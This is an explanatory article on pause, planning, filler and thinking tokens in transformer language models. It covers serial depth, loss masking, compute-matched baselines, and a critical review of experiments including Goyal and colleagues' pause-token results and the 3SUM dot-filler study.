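# Pause tokens, planning tokens and other learned delay tokens in language models

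## How inserted tokens change what a transformer computes

Pause tokens, planning tokens and their relatives are extra symbols added to a language model's text, usually to give the model more computation before it predicts the next word. A pause token is a learned symbol with no meaning. An experimenter inserts it and usually ignores the model's output there. A planning token is a learned symbol that the model writes before a step of reasoning to label the kind of step to come. Some researchers use filler tokens, which are ordinary symbols, such as dots, put in place of reasoning. Others train the model to write a thought, or internal rationale, which is a short text between two words of a document that is hidden from the user and helps predict what follows. Models trained in these ways often score better than models that are not, but the reason is hard to establish because inserting a token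 changes several things at once.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pause token with two models. In the larger one, each embedding has 2,048 numbers and the whole network has about a billion.

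The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in that model. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings information from earlier positions into the current one. The layer computes a query from the current vector and a key from every vector in view, turns the matches between them into weights that sum to one, and adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in those proportions. The second part, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that came in, so that, in the account of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the embedding receives one update after another on its way up the stack. If Norm stands for a rescaling step, a layer turns the vector vₖ at position k into v′ₖ as follows:

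aₖ = Norm(vₖ + Attention(vₖ; v₁, …, vₖ))

v′ₖ = Norm(aₖ + FeedForward(aₖ))

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. It draws one token, appends it to the text and runs again. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change between runs, so the software stores them in the KV cache and each new run processes only the new position.

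A transformer computes one vector per token in each layer, so it predicts token K+1 from K vectors per layer, whether the next word is trivial or the answer to a difficult problem. Goyal and colleagues regard this limit as an accident of design, and they insert pause tokens so that the model can compute more vectors before it predicts the next word.

In next-token training, the model assigns a probability at every position to the token that actually comes next in the text. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of this probability (in nats if the logarithm is natural), and training adjusts the parameters, including the embeddings, to lower the average loss. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of that average. The gradient of the loss at one position also flows back through attention to the earlier positions that fed into it. *The State-Prediction Separation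 Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) points out that each position therefore both predicts the next token and supplies keys and values that help later positions predict theirs.

### Width and depth

Adding pause tokens after a prompt increases a transformer's computational width, the number of positions it processes in parallel in each layer. It does not increase the computational depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. In a 24-layer model, a 100-token prompt takes 100 × 24 = 2,400 layer operations, where a layer operation is the work of one layer at one position. Ten pause tokens raise the count to 110 × 24 = 2,640 and the width from 100 to 110. The depth stays at 24 because the pauses are known in advance, so the model can process all 110 positions in parallel, one layer after another.

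It is different if the model writes the ten tokens itself. The first of them exists only once the prompt has passed through all 24 layers. The model then feeds it back in at the bottom, 24 more operations yield the second, and so on. The answer comes at the end of the eleventh pass, after a chain of 11 × 24 = 264 operations. (Goyal and colleagues give the depth as roughly the number of written tokens times the number of layers, which would be 240; the other 24 are the answer's own pass.)

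| | Vectors per layer | Layer operations | Longest serial path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 100 | 2,400 | 24 |
| Prompt and 10 pause tokens | 110 | 2,640 | 24 |
| Prompt and 10 tokens written by the model | 110 | 2,640 | 264 |

Pause tokens and written tokens require the same number of operations in this count. The model has to generate written tokens in sequence, which is slower but lets it build each step on the result of the last.

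That second advantage exists only when the model could have written a different token, because otherwise the token carries no result forward. A model that has learned to write ten dots every time gains nothing from writing them itself, since an experimenter could insert the same ten dots beforehand and get the same answer from a path of 24.

Counting in layers is a little crude, because a layer contains many smaller steps, and some of them depend on the length of the text. Attention adds up one term per position, and adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, put the serial depth of one pass at roughly

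L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. The term for the length of the text is 7 at 100 tokens and still 7 at 110, so the ten pauses leave even this finer count where it was. It would take a great many pauses to add much depth.

The best-known way of letting a model write tokens before its answer is chain of thought, in which the model reasons in words. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a transformer can carry out a long serial computation only by passing intermediate results through the tokens it writes, so on hard enough tasks some of the reasoning has to appear there. This is why people hope that an overseer may be able to tell what the model is doing by reading those tokens, a property known as monitorability.

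### Leaving the inserted token out of the loss

Next-token training would ordinarily teach the model to predict inserted pause tokens, although nobody wants the model to produce them. Goyal and colleagues considered this "a pointless distraction" and used loss masking, which leaves chosen positions out of the training objective.

Take the words "the cat sat", with a pause after "cat". At "cat" the next token is the pause, and training skips that prediction. At the pause the next token is "sat", and training keeps it. If three pauses stand in a row, only the output at the third one counts. In symbols, let S be the set of positions whose next token is a pause. The loss on a sequence x₁, …, xₙ is then

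−Σ log p(xₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₖ), summed over every k from 1 to n − 1 that is not in S.

When the loss for predicting a pause token is masked, the pause's embedding is still trained along with the rest of the model, because later positions attend to its keys and values and their losses send gradients back to it. The mask removes only the prediction target at the token before the pause. In ordinary training, the vector at "cat" is trained to predict "sat". If a pause is inserted between them and the loss is unmasked, that vector is trained to predict the pause instead. If the loss is masked, the vector has no prediction target and serves only later positions.

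Methods differ in whether they train the model to predict the pauses. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, describe the earlier methods in a common notation, with a function that selects where the pauses go and a set of positions that the loss omits. By their account, Goyal and colleagues leave the pauses out of the loss, while Liu and colleagues (2026), who put pauses at the ends of sentences, train the model to predict them.

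### Three questions for any method

The methods differ in whether the experimenter or the model chooses the token, whether the token's identity carries information (a different token in the same place would have meant something different), and whether the model is trained to predict the token.

| | Who chooses it | Does its identity carry information? | Is the model trained to predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
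| Pause token | Experimenter | No | Usually not |
| Filler token | Usually the experimenter | No | In some experiments |
| Planning token | Model | Yes, the kind of step to come | Yes |
| Thought | Model | Yes, in its words | Indirectly: training favours thoughts that improve the prediction of what follows |
| Chain of thought | Model | Yes, in its words | Yes |

The answers to the first two questions together determine the depth of the computation. A token lengthens the useful serial path only if the model chooses it and its identity varies with what the model has computed. The third question concerns how training affects the rest of the network, as the case of "cat" shows.

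*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), classifies these tokens differently. It separates explicit reasoning, where the steps appear as text, from implicit reasoning, where they stay inside the network, and groups pause, filler and planning tokens under implicit reasoning as "signal-guided control". This grouping is reasonable for questions about visible text, but for questions about computation it combines tokens that add only width with tokens that can also add depth.

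### Where a gain could come from

If a model trained with inserted tokens answers more questions correctly than one trained without them, there are at least four possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

Pause tokens are named for the idea that they let a model do more computation in parallel. Ten pause tokens add ten vectors per layer, which gives the model room for ten more intermediate results that the answer can draw on. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) shows that pauses enlarge the set of functions that a transformer of fixed depth can compute. The theorem shows that suitable parameters exist, but it doesn't establish whether training finds them.

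The second possible explanation is that inserted tokens add information. A planning token that labels the next step as a multiplication gives the model information that the text so far did not contain. A pause token is the same everywhere, so its identity adds no information, but its position might. If the experimenter always puts pauses at the end of a reasoning step, the model may benefit from having the end of the step marked rather than from the delay.

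Third, a new token adds trainable parameters. For a single pause token, these are unlikely to matter. Goyal and colleagues count 1,024 extra parameters, although they list an embedding size of 2,048 for the model. Either way, the addition is about one or two millionths of the total. Added parameters could matter more in methods that add many tokens, or extra components to place them.

The last possible explanation is that pauses change what the model learns during training. Masked pauses alter which predictions each position has to make, and therefore how training updates the parameters. Some of the effect may remain when the model later runs without pauses. Kim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one family of synthetic number sequences and then on a second family, either normally or with a masked pause after every number. Both versions learned the second family equally well, but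 loss on the first settled near 6 nats after normal training and near 1.5 with the pauses, so the pauses had protected what the model already knew. This benefit has little to do with computing for longer before an answer, though the experiment doesn't show how far it carries over to real text.

### Why the baseline needs the same computation

A model with pauses does more computation per word than a model without them, so if it performs better, that may show only that more computation helps. The useful comparison is with a compute-matched baseline, which is a model without inserted tokens that gets the same amount of computation in another form, such as more training text or more layers.

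In the worked count, ten pauses add 240 layer operations to a 24-layer model. One more layer would add 100 over a 100-token prompt, so ten pauses take roughly as much computation as 2.4 extra layers. Goyal and colleagues make this calculation and argue that two more layers, which would add about 10 per cent to the parameter count, could not have produced their largest improvement from pauses, 18 percentage points on a reading-comprehension test. They are probably right, but they rely on general experience with larger models rather than on training a 26-layer model.

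Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, show how much a pause's measured benefit can depend on the baseline. They trained a billion-parameter model with a variant of the pause that takes up no position in the text. The first pass through the layers only prepares keys and values, and a second pass makes each prediction. After 100 billion tokens of text, the model's loss was 2.8673 nats, 0.0284 lower than the standard model's 2.8957, but the second pass had multiplied the arithmetic by about 1.9. The standard model's loss falls by about 0.037 nats each time its training text doubles, so with 1.9 times the text it would reach roughly 2.861, about 0.006 below the two-pass model. This estimate is partly extrapolated, because they measured the standard model only up to 150 billion tokens. When they used the second pass only for the later part of training,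 a gain of 0.005 to 0.009 nats remained after the same adjustment for arithmetic.

"The same computation" can mean several things. If computation is measured in hours on the same machines instead of in arithmetic operations, Langford and colleagues' full version is ahead by 0.005, because the second pass uses the hardware more efficiently. Goyal and colleagues gave both of their models 200 billion tokens in the first stage of training, counting pauses, so the pause model had no extra computation at that stage and was trained on about a tenth less real text. It did have extra computation in fine-tuning and in use, and the baseline was given nothing to compensate.

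Matching the computation also does not distinguish the other possible explanations from one another. To do that, experimenters have to change one feature at a time, for example by replacing informative labels with a single constant symbol, moving the pauses to random places, or training with pauses and testing without them. Monea and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a design that Langford and colleagues later made more efficient. They insert a token after every word, make the prediction there, and let later positions attend mainly to the original words. In their largest model, this lowered the loss by 0.068 nats. A control with the same extra step, but with the inserted position used for both prediction and memory, lowered it by 0.048 nats. On these figures, which come from one training run each, the extra step alone accounts for about 70 per cent of the improvement, and using separate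 positions for prediction and memory accounts for the rest.

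## Pause tokens in pretraining and fine-tuning

Goyal and colleagues ran the first extensive tests of pause tokens, and later researchers have mostly built on their method or used it as a baseline. They trained two models, with 136 million and about 1.3 billion parameters. The models were first pretrained to predict general text, then fine-tuned on examples of a single task. Goyal and colleagues put pauses in one stage, in both or in neither. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks when both stages included pauses, but results were mixed when only fine-tuning did.

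### Inserting the pauses

Goyal and colleagues pretrained on C4, a large collection of English web pages, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. They inserted copies of one learned token at random places in each sequence, as many as 10 per cent of its length (about 205), then trimmed the sequence back to 2,048 tokens. They chose random places because ordinary text has no boundary between a question and its answer where a delay would naturally go. They masked the loss as in the "cat" example.

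Fine-tuning examples do have such a boundary. There they placed M copies of the pause, either 10 or 50, between the prompt and the answer t₁, …, t_T, and trained the model only on the answer:

−Σ log p(tₖ₊₁ | prompt, M pauses, t₁, …, tₖ), summed over k from 0 to T − 1.

The model predicts the first token of the answer at the last pause. At inference, the experimenter appends the same number of pauses, so every question in a task gets the same delay, however easy it is.

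The pauses in pretraining don't closely match those in fine-tuning. If pauses are inserted at independent random positions, a run of ten almost never occurs in the pretraining text, so blocks of ten first appear in fine-tuning. Pretraining can accustom the model to using an occasional extra position, but the model has to learn from the fine-tuning examples how to spread computation over ten or fifty.

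### The four combinations

Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned each version of the larger model five times per task. The table gives the average scores, with a slash between those for 10 and 50 pauses.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (find the answer in a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 / 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 / 55.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 26.9 | 28.8 / 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 / 32.3 |
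| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.5 | 6.9 / 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 / 7.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.4 / 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 / 18.5 |
| WebQuestions (recall of facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 / 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 / 16.0 |
| Natural Questions (recall of facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 / 26.9 |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 / 30.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 / 31.6 |
| PhysicalIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 73.9 / 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 / 74.2 |
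| HellaSwag (choose the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 / 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 / 37.8 |

The first six scores are percentages of answers that match the reference, and the last three are F1 scores, which balance wrong answers against missed ones.

With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, every task but HellaSwag improved. SQuAD improved the most. Goyal and colleagues report a gain of 18 points, although their averages show gains of 15.3 points with 10 pauses and 19.5 with 50. CommonsenseQA rose by about 8 points, and GSM8K rose from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent.

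When pauses were added only in fine-tuning, about five tasks improved, and by less than when pretraining also included pauses. GSM8K scores fell with either number of pauses, and WebQuestions scores fell from 13.7 to 9.0 with 10 pauses. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that ordinary pretraining biases a model towards "quick" computation, which keeps it from fully using pauses added later.

In 2026 Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a much stronger model of similar size, with appended pauses in fine-tuning only. The results were again mixed. The model's average on five mathematics tests fell from 51.4 to 50.5, while its average on four programming tests rose from 65.2 to 66.6. But the same model improved on both when they put masked pauses at the ends of reasoning steps. Ordinary pretraining therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from pauses in fine-tuning, and the placement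 of the pauses was part of the problem.

The runs with pauses only in pretraining use the same amount of computation per answer as the standard runs, because neither has pauses in fine-tuning or at inference. Any difference between their scores must therefore come from how pretraining changed the parameters. On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, this difference accounts for most of the best gain from pauses (1.2 of 1.7 points and 0.8 of 0.9). On SQuAD and CommonsenseQA, it accounts for about a tenth (2.0 of 19.5 points and 0.8 of 7.9), and differences that small are within the variation between runs.

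Goyal and colleagues conclude from this that on most tasks the gains must come from delayed computation at inference. That conclusion is slightly stronger than these runs support, because pauses in fine-tuning also change how training updates the model, and every run in the table with pauses in fine-tuning also has them at inference.

The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks. CommonsenseQA again rose by up to 8 points, but SQuAD, which had gained the most at 1.3 billion parameters, no longer improved. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since a small model has more need of extra capacity. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may have too few parameters to do different things at the different positions, which fits their theorem about when pauses can help. But they trained only two sizes, once each, so it is hard to say whether size was the reason.

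### Changing the number and place of the pauses

The best number of pauses differed between tasks. On SQuAD, the first ten pauses added 15.3 points and the next forty added another 4.2. On GSM8K, ten pauses worked best, and with fifty, accuracy fell almost to the baseline, so the model evidently can't just ignore pauses that don't help. Goyal and colleagues suspect that too many uninformative positions overwhelm the attention mechanism.

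*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) tests pauses on a synthetic task in which a model memorises the links of a graph in its parameters and has to produce a path through it. Appending pauses to the prompt, in training and at inference, raised accuracy for a given amount of training time, and the model learned faster with more pauses. This doesn't conflict with each natural-language task having its own best number of pauses, because the experiment measures speed of learning on one narrow task.

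Goyal and colleagues also tried putting the pauses before the prompt instead of after it. With pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning, this beat the baseline, but appended pauses did as well or better on the six tasks they compared. Appending scored slightly higher on CommonsenseQA (34.8 against 34.5) and much higher on SQuAD (55.9 against 44.0). With pauses only in fine-tuning, neither placement was consistently better.

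Pauses placed before a question can help because, in fine-tuning and at inference, Goyal and colleagues let every position in the prompt attend to every other. The pauses could therefore carry information about the question whether they came before or after it. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, pauses before the question would produce the same vectors whatever the question was. An equal number of pauses requires the same computation in both arrangements, so the amount of computation can't explain a 12-point difference between them on SQuAD. One possible explanation is the position where the answer begins. With appended pauses, the model makes its first prediction at a pause, which has no word of its own to represent, while with prepended pauses it makes that prediction at the last token of the question.

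A further test varied the number of pauses at inference. A model fine-tuned with 10 pauses tolerated 5 to 25 and stayed above the baseline with 5. With no pauses, the model trained with them in both pretraining and fine-tuning deteriorated drastically and did worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning. Some of this drop probably comes from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing computation. Fine-tuning had always trained the model to begin its answer at a pause. Without pauses, it has to begin at the last token of the prompt, where fine-tuning never trained it to predict anything.

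Finally, they added 10 or 50 full stops after the prompt for the ordinary model, without training it to use them. This didn't improve its results. Lanham and colleagues had already found the same when they replaced reasoning with dots. Full stops add as many vectors per layer as pauses do, so extra positions alone are not enough, and a model has to learn to use them. The test doesn't show whether the learned symbol matters, because the model given full stops also lacked the training. Testing that would require training a model with full stops in the same places as the pauses.

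### How reliable the gains are

The five runs per task allow a rough check against chance. On six of the eight improved tasks, the difference between the best pause score and the baseline is more than three times its standard error. On the other two, GSM8K and WebQuestions, it is only about twice. These errors cover only the randomness of fine-tuning, because all five runs started from the same pretrained model. Goyal and colleagues had no second pair of pretrained models, so they could not measure how much results vary by chance between pretraining runs.

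Goyal and colleagues also reported the better of the two pause counts for their main results, which favours the pauses a little. If 10 and 50 pauses were equally good, picking the higher of two five-run averages would add about a quarter of the standard deviation between runs to the reported score. That could account for up to 0.2 of the 1-point gain on GSM8K and about half a point of the 19.5-point gain on SQuAD. However, they tuned the learning rate and batch size for the standard model and used the same values for all the others, which worked against the pauses.

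A larger reservation is that the models were weak. A score of 36.4 on SQuAD is low for a task whose answers appear in the passage, and it leaves a lot of room for almost any change to improve it. On GSM8K, the best pause model answered 8.5 per cent of the questions correctly. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-1.7B answered 82.4 per cent correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.7 per cent with appended pauses. The 2023 results are good evidence that a model can learn to use pauses, but they are a poor guide to how much a present-day model would gain.

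Then there is the comparison with a larger model. In an appendix, Goyal and colleagues count the multiplications in one pass over n tokens through L layers, with vectors of h numbers, as

L × (12nh² + 2n²h).

The paper's formula has separate symbols for the number and size of the attention heads; the version here covers the usual case, in which the heads' combined width equals the vector's. The second term, for comparing each position with every other, is less than 1 per cent of the total for a 100-token prompt in the paper's larger model. Total computation is then nearly proportional to n × L, so p pauses add about as much computation as pL/n extra layers. Ten pauses with a 100-token prompt in a 24-layer model are equivalent to about 2.4 extra layers.

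Goyal and colleagues argue that so few extra layers could not have produced their 18-point gain on SQuAD. They attribute that gain to 10 pauses, but it came with 50. By the same formula, 50 pauses take as much computation as 12 extra layers, which would give the model 36 layers and nearly 2 billion parameters. For a 200-token prompt, the equivalent would be 6 layers. It is less obvious that a model with 12 more layers would not make a comparable gain. The argument is stronger for 10 pauses, which raised the score by 15.3 points with the added computation of 2.4 layers.

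Their estimate for attention heads seems to contain an error. They find that ten pauses take as much computation as about three extra heads, each as wide as the whole vector, and that these heads would add 48 million parameters. But three such heads need about 50 million parameters in each layer, or about 1.2 billion across 24 layers. That would nearly double the size of the model, so the estimate can't support their claim that using the computation for extra heads would bring no significant improvement.

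Later researchers trained models for comparisons of this kind, but they used pretraining loss or general tests instead of Goyal and colleagues' fine-tuned tasks. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) pretrained models on 26 billion tokens and gave several designs about four times the computation of a plain model at inference. At 70 million parameters, the version with pauses reached a validation loss of 2.79 nats, and a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same layers several times, reached 2.71. Looping adds sequential steps, while pauses only add parallel computation, so at this size the model made better use of depth. It was half the size of the smaller model that Goyal and colleagues trained, which already gained less from pauses than their larger one.

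*StateLoop* (2026) includes a similar baseline at 1.4 billion parameters, with three pauses after every text token. Its budget of 30 billion training tokens counts only the original text, so the pauses increase the number of positions fourfold. In the 2023 experiments, the pauses counted toward the budget. Comparing results for "pause tokens" across papers therefore requires checking whether the training budget includes the pauses.

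Langford and colleagues compared a standard model with the pause variant that adds a second pass but takes up no position in the text, both at a billion parameters. After 100 billion training tokens, the pause variant's combined score on 21 multiple-choice tasks was 0.347, against 0.327 for the standard model. The pause variant had taken 57 per cent more machine time, however, and the standard model reached 0.348 when trained on 50 per cent more text, so the advantage vanished once both had similar resources. When they switched the second pass on only for the last quarter of training, the model scored 0.348 with only 14 per cent more machine time. The standard error of these scores is about 0.01, so differences in the third decimal are not meaningful.

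### Memory tokens and thinking tokens

Researchers had added meaningless tokens to language models before 2023, at first to give them memory. In *Memory Transformer*, Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020) observed that a transformer stores information about a whole text in the same vectors that represent its individual words. So they put 5 to 20 memory tokens in front of the input, and every other position could write to them and read from them through attention. Each memory token had its own learned vector, whereas all of Goyal and colleagues' pause tokens share one.

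BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference. On German-to-English translation, a six-layer model's BLEU score rose from 24.65 to 25.07 with 10 memory tokens and to 25.58 with 20. A four-layer model gained only about 0.15 with either number of tokens. In a language model, 20 memory tokens lowered the perplexity from 24.09 to 23.95. Burtsev and colleagues also tried adding the tokens only during fine-tuning, using BERT, which Google had pretrained to fill in missing words. With 5 tokens, BERT's score for judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 65.0 to 68.0, but with 20 it was 65.3. Its score for recognising grammatical sentences fell in both cases. Goyal and colleagues saw a parallel with their own mixed results from adding pauses only during fine-tuning.

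Burtsev and colleagues also tested whether the tokens were still needed after training. They reasoned that if a trained model translated just as well without them, the memory must have helped only with learning. When they removed the tokens, the score of the model with 20 fell from 25.58 to 3.87, and they concluded that the model depended on its memory. Their other measurements make this less clear. The score of the model with 10 memory tokens fell from 25.07 to 11.75 with none and to 7.87 with 30. Surplus tokens did more harm than missing ones, so much of the damage must come from using a different number of tokens than in training. The same caution applies to Goyal and colleagues' test without pauses.

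Memory tokens later developed separately. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) traces them to the recurrent memory transformer of 2022, which carries the tokens from one segment of a long text to the next. It finds the same mechanism in image models, where extra tokens called registers absorb unusually large vectors that would otherwise disturb the attention patterns.

The idea of giving a model extra time to compute came from Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Thinking Tokens for Language Modeling*, first presented in 2023. They inserted a "thinking token" after every word so that the model could run more calculations before the next one. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a running state. Each inserted token adds another update and so lengthens the serial path, unlike a pause in a transformer. One might therefore have expected thinking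 tokens to be more useful in an LSTM.

They were not, at least on average. After Herel and Mikolov left the thinking tokens themselves out of the count, the perplexity was as follows:

| Text | Plain LSTM | 1 thinking token | 2 thinking tokens | 3 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia) | 76.8 | 82.4 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
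| Economics textbook | 49.0 | 51.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics questions | 19.8 | 19.8 | 21.0 | 24.4 |

Perplexity stayed the same at best, and each additional token made it worse. Herel and Mikolov suggest that the network loses information about the earlier text while it processes the extra tokens, a problem transformers avoid because they can still attend to the original words.

Their case for the method rests on individual sentences, which they found by searching for the largest differences between the two models. One of them is "What is the remainder when 8922293 is divided by 263? 18", where the thinking tokens lowered the perplexity from 16.8 to 13.1. But the probabilities they list for each word show that the model did not get better at division. The probability of the answer, 18, fell from 0.0202 to 0.0192 with thinking tokens. More than half of the improvement comes from the word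 "remainder", whose probability rose from 0.06 to 0.39, and most of the rest comes from the number 8922293. Both are part of the question, so no calculation could have predicted them. Goyal and colleagues later gave a generous summary of the paper, describing it as finding small perplexity gains on reasoning tasks.

### The single-embedding explanation

Herel also worked on a less favourable study the following year. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, Vennam, Valente and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in transformers and compared it with chain of thought. They trained a GPT-2-style model, based on an early OpenAI design, to multiply numbers. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a billion-parameter model from Meta, on GSM8K and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

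| Training | 2-digit multiplication | 3-digit multiplication | GSM8K | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 37.2 |
| Thinking tokens | 7.3 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 37.2 |
| Chain of thought | 91.9 | 66.3 | 18.7 | 42.0 |
| Both | 92.3 | 67.8 | 17.5 | 39.6 |

Thinking tokens helped a little with two-digit multiplication, made no difference on OpenBookQA and lowered the score on GSM8K. Chain of thought was far better throughout, but it has two advantages that thinking tokens lack. Its training data contain the intermediate calculations, and the model can build each written step on the last. The comparison with the first row is more informative, and it is consistent with Goyal and colleagues' finding that pauses introduced only in fine-tuning can lower accuracy on GSM8K.

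Vennam and colleagues attribute the poor performance of thinking tokens to their single shared embedding. Each training update to this embedding sums the gradients from every place where the token occurs. The token might be most useful for storing a carried digit in one place and for marking the end of a sum in another, so the gradients point in different directions and largely cancel out. They argue that chain of thought gets a clearer signal because each step has its own tokens.

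To test this, Vennam and colleagues measured how far the embedding moved from its starting value during training and summed its gradients, reasoning that inconsistent gradients would nearly cancel out. The embedding of a single thinking token hardly moved, and its summed gradient was the smallest of all the tokens they tracked. When they introduced two thinking tokens with separate embeddings, both embeddings moved well away from their starting values and accumulated large gradients, which the researchers took as confirmation.

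The test supports only part of the explanation. Vennam and colleagues report no accuracy for the model with two embeddings, so there is no evidence that clearer gradients led to better answers, which was the point to be explained. The accumulated gradient could also be small because the model has learned to ignore the thinking token, so that changing the token's embedding makes little difference to the loss. They planned to measure how much the gradient's direction varied, which would have helped to distinguish the two cases, but they give no result.

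The reasoning is also open to question, because language models normally share an embedding across contexts. The digit 3 has one embedding and plays different parts in different calculations, including those in a chain of thought, yet models learn to use it. They can do so because the embedding is only the starting vector at a position. After a few layers of attention, the vectors at two pauses can be quite different. For the same reason, a pause might work well even if its embedding never changed during training, as long as the other parameters adapted to it.

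Goyal and colleagues' results were already evidence against the explanation as a general rule, since their larger model gained at least 15 points on SQuAD with one embedding for all its pauses. Langford and colleagues have since studied what such an embedding learns, using a design in which every prediction starts from the same learned vector, so it serves more contexts than any thinking token. The vector grew about 40-fold during training. This growth has no effect because the model rescales the vector before using it, but the vector's direction shifted towards the most common next tokens, such as the comma, the full stop and "the". A shared embedding can evidently receive a consistent signal when every prediction depends on it. The embedding that Vennam and colleagues observed may have stayed still because their model had not learned to use the token, rather than the other way round.

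## What extra token positions can and cannot compute

It is hard to tell from test scores what a model computes at a pause, because nobody knows which intermediate results a question from SQuAD or CommonsenseQA requires. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) chose a task whose required intermediate results are known. It calls for many small, independent calculations, and a small transformer learned to do them at a row of dots. Later proofs establish which additional problems a transformer can solve with such padding. They also show that, with a fixed number of layers, no amount of padding lets a model work through an arbitrarily long series of steps that each need the result of the previous one.

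### Three items that add up to zero

The task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. In Pfau and colleagues' version, each item is a short row of digits. The model has to add each place separately and keep only the last digit of the sum. For a list x₁, …, xₙ, the answer is "true" if there are three different positions i, j and k with

xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10) in every place.

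One of their examples is the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13. The answer is "true" because the first digits of B, C and D add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and their second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. A systematic way to find such a triple is to add up every pair and look for a third item that cancels the sum.

| Pair | Sum | Item needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | 30 | No |
| A and C | 27 | 83 | No |
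| A and D | 18 | 92 | No |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | Yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | Yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | Yes, B |

No row of the table depends on any other, so a transformer with a dot for each pair can process all the pairs at once. In one layer, each dot attends to two items and adds them. In the next, it attends to the whole list and checks for the item needed. The final position then attends to the dots and outputs "true" if any of them has a match. This takes the same few layers for 14 items as for 4, although the number of pairs grows from 6 to 91.

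Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million examples. Half of the examples had the pair sums written out before the answer, and half had dots in their place. With six items of three digits each, the model learned the task with or without dots. With 12 items, it scored 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without them, which they describe as near-random, even after five times as many passes through the data. Longer items also made the dots necessary. In lists of eight, the gap appeared once each item had six digits.

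A difference in training weakens this comparison. Half of the training examples for the model with dots had the pair sums written out, while the model without dots was trained on bare answers. In the runs with longer items, the training data for the model without dots did include some written reasoning, but it was serial and did not teach the same method.

A second task partly makes up for this. In 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that add up to zero, but random offsets change every digit, and only the last token of the prompt identifies which of ten sets of offsets applies. The filler repeats the changed items with dots between them. The best of five runs scored 93.6 per cent with filler, 78.7 without it and 95.1 with the decoded items written out. Always giving the most common answer would score 63. On this task, Pfau and colleagues did try giving the version without filler some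 written-out examples, and it did worse. The task also illustrates another use for positions after the prompt. A model that reads from left to right can't decode the items until it reaches the last token, which identifies the offsets.

To check that the dots held useful information, Pfau and colleagues froze all but the last attention layer of a model trained on lists of 14 items with 184 dots, then retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with 60 per cent of them. That share is roughly what the pair method would need, since 14 items make 91 pairs, about half of 184.

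The retrained layer might have computed the answer itself. A control experiment repeated the procedure on a model trained on lists of ten single digits, which a transformer can solve without filler. That model reached full accuracy with only 2 per cent of its dots, the smallest share tested. The dots therefore mattered only for the harder problem. The experiment doesn't show which pair each dot handles, or whether the model uses the pair method at all.

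The model learned to use dots only when its training included the written pair sums. When trained on only dots and answers, it scored about 71 per cent on lists of 14 in all three runs, no better than without dots. Pfau and colleagues also tried mixing the dots with serial reasoning, in which the text works out a triple's next digit only if the previous digits cancelled. In eight of nine runs, the model gained nothing from the dots. In the ninth, it scored above 95 per cent on lists of ten but still scored 93.0 per cent with nine-tenths of the dots removed, so it hardly used them.

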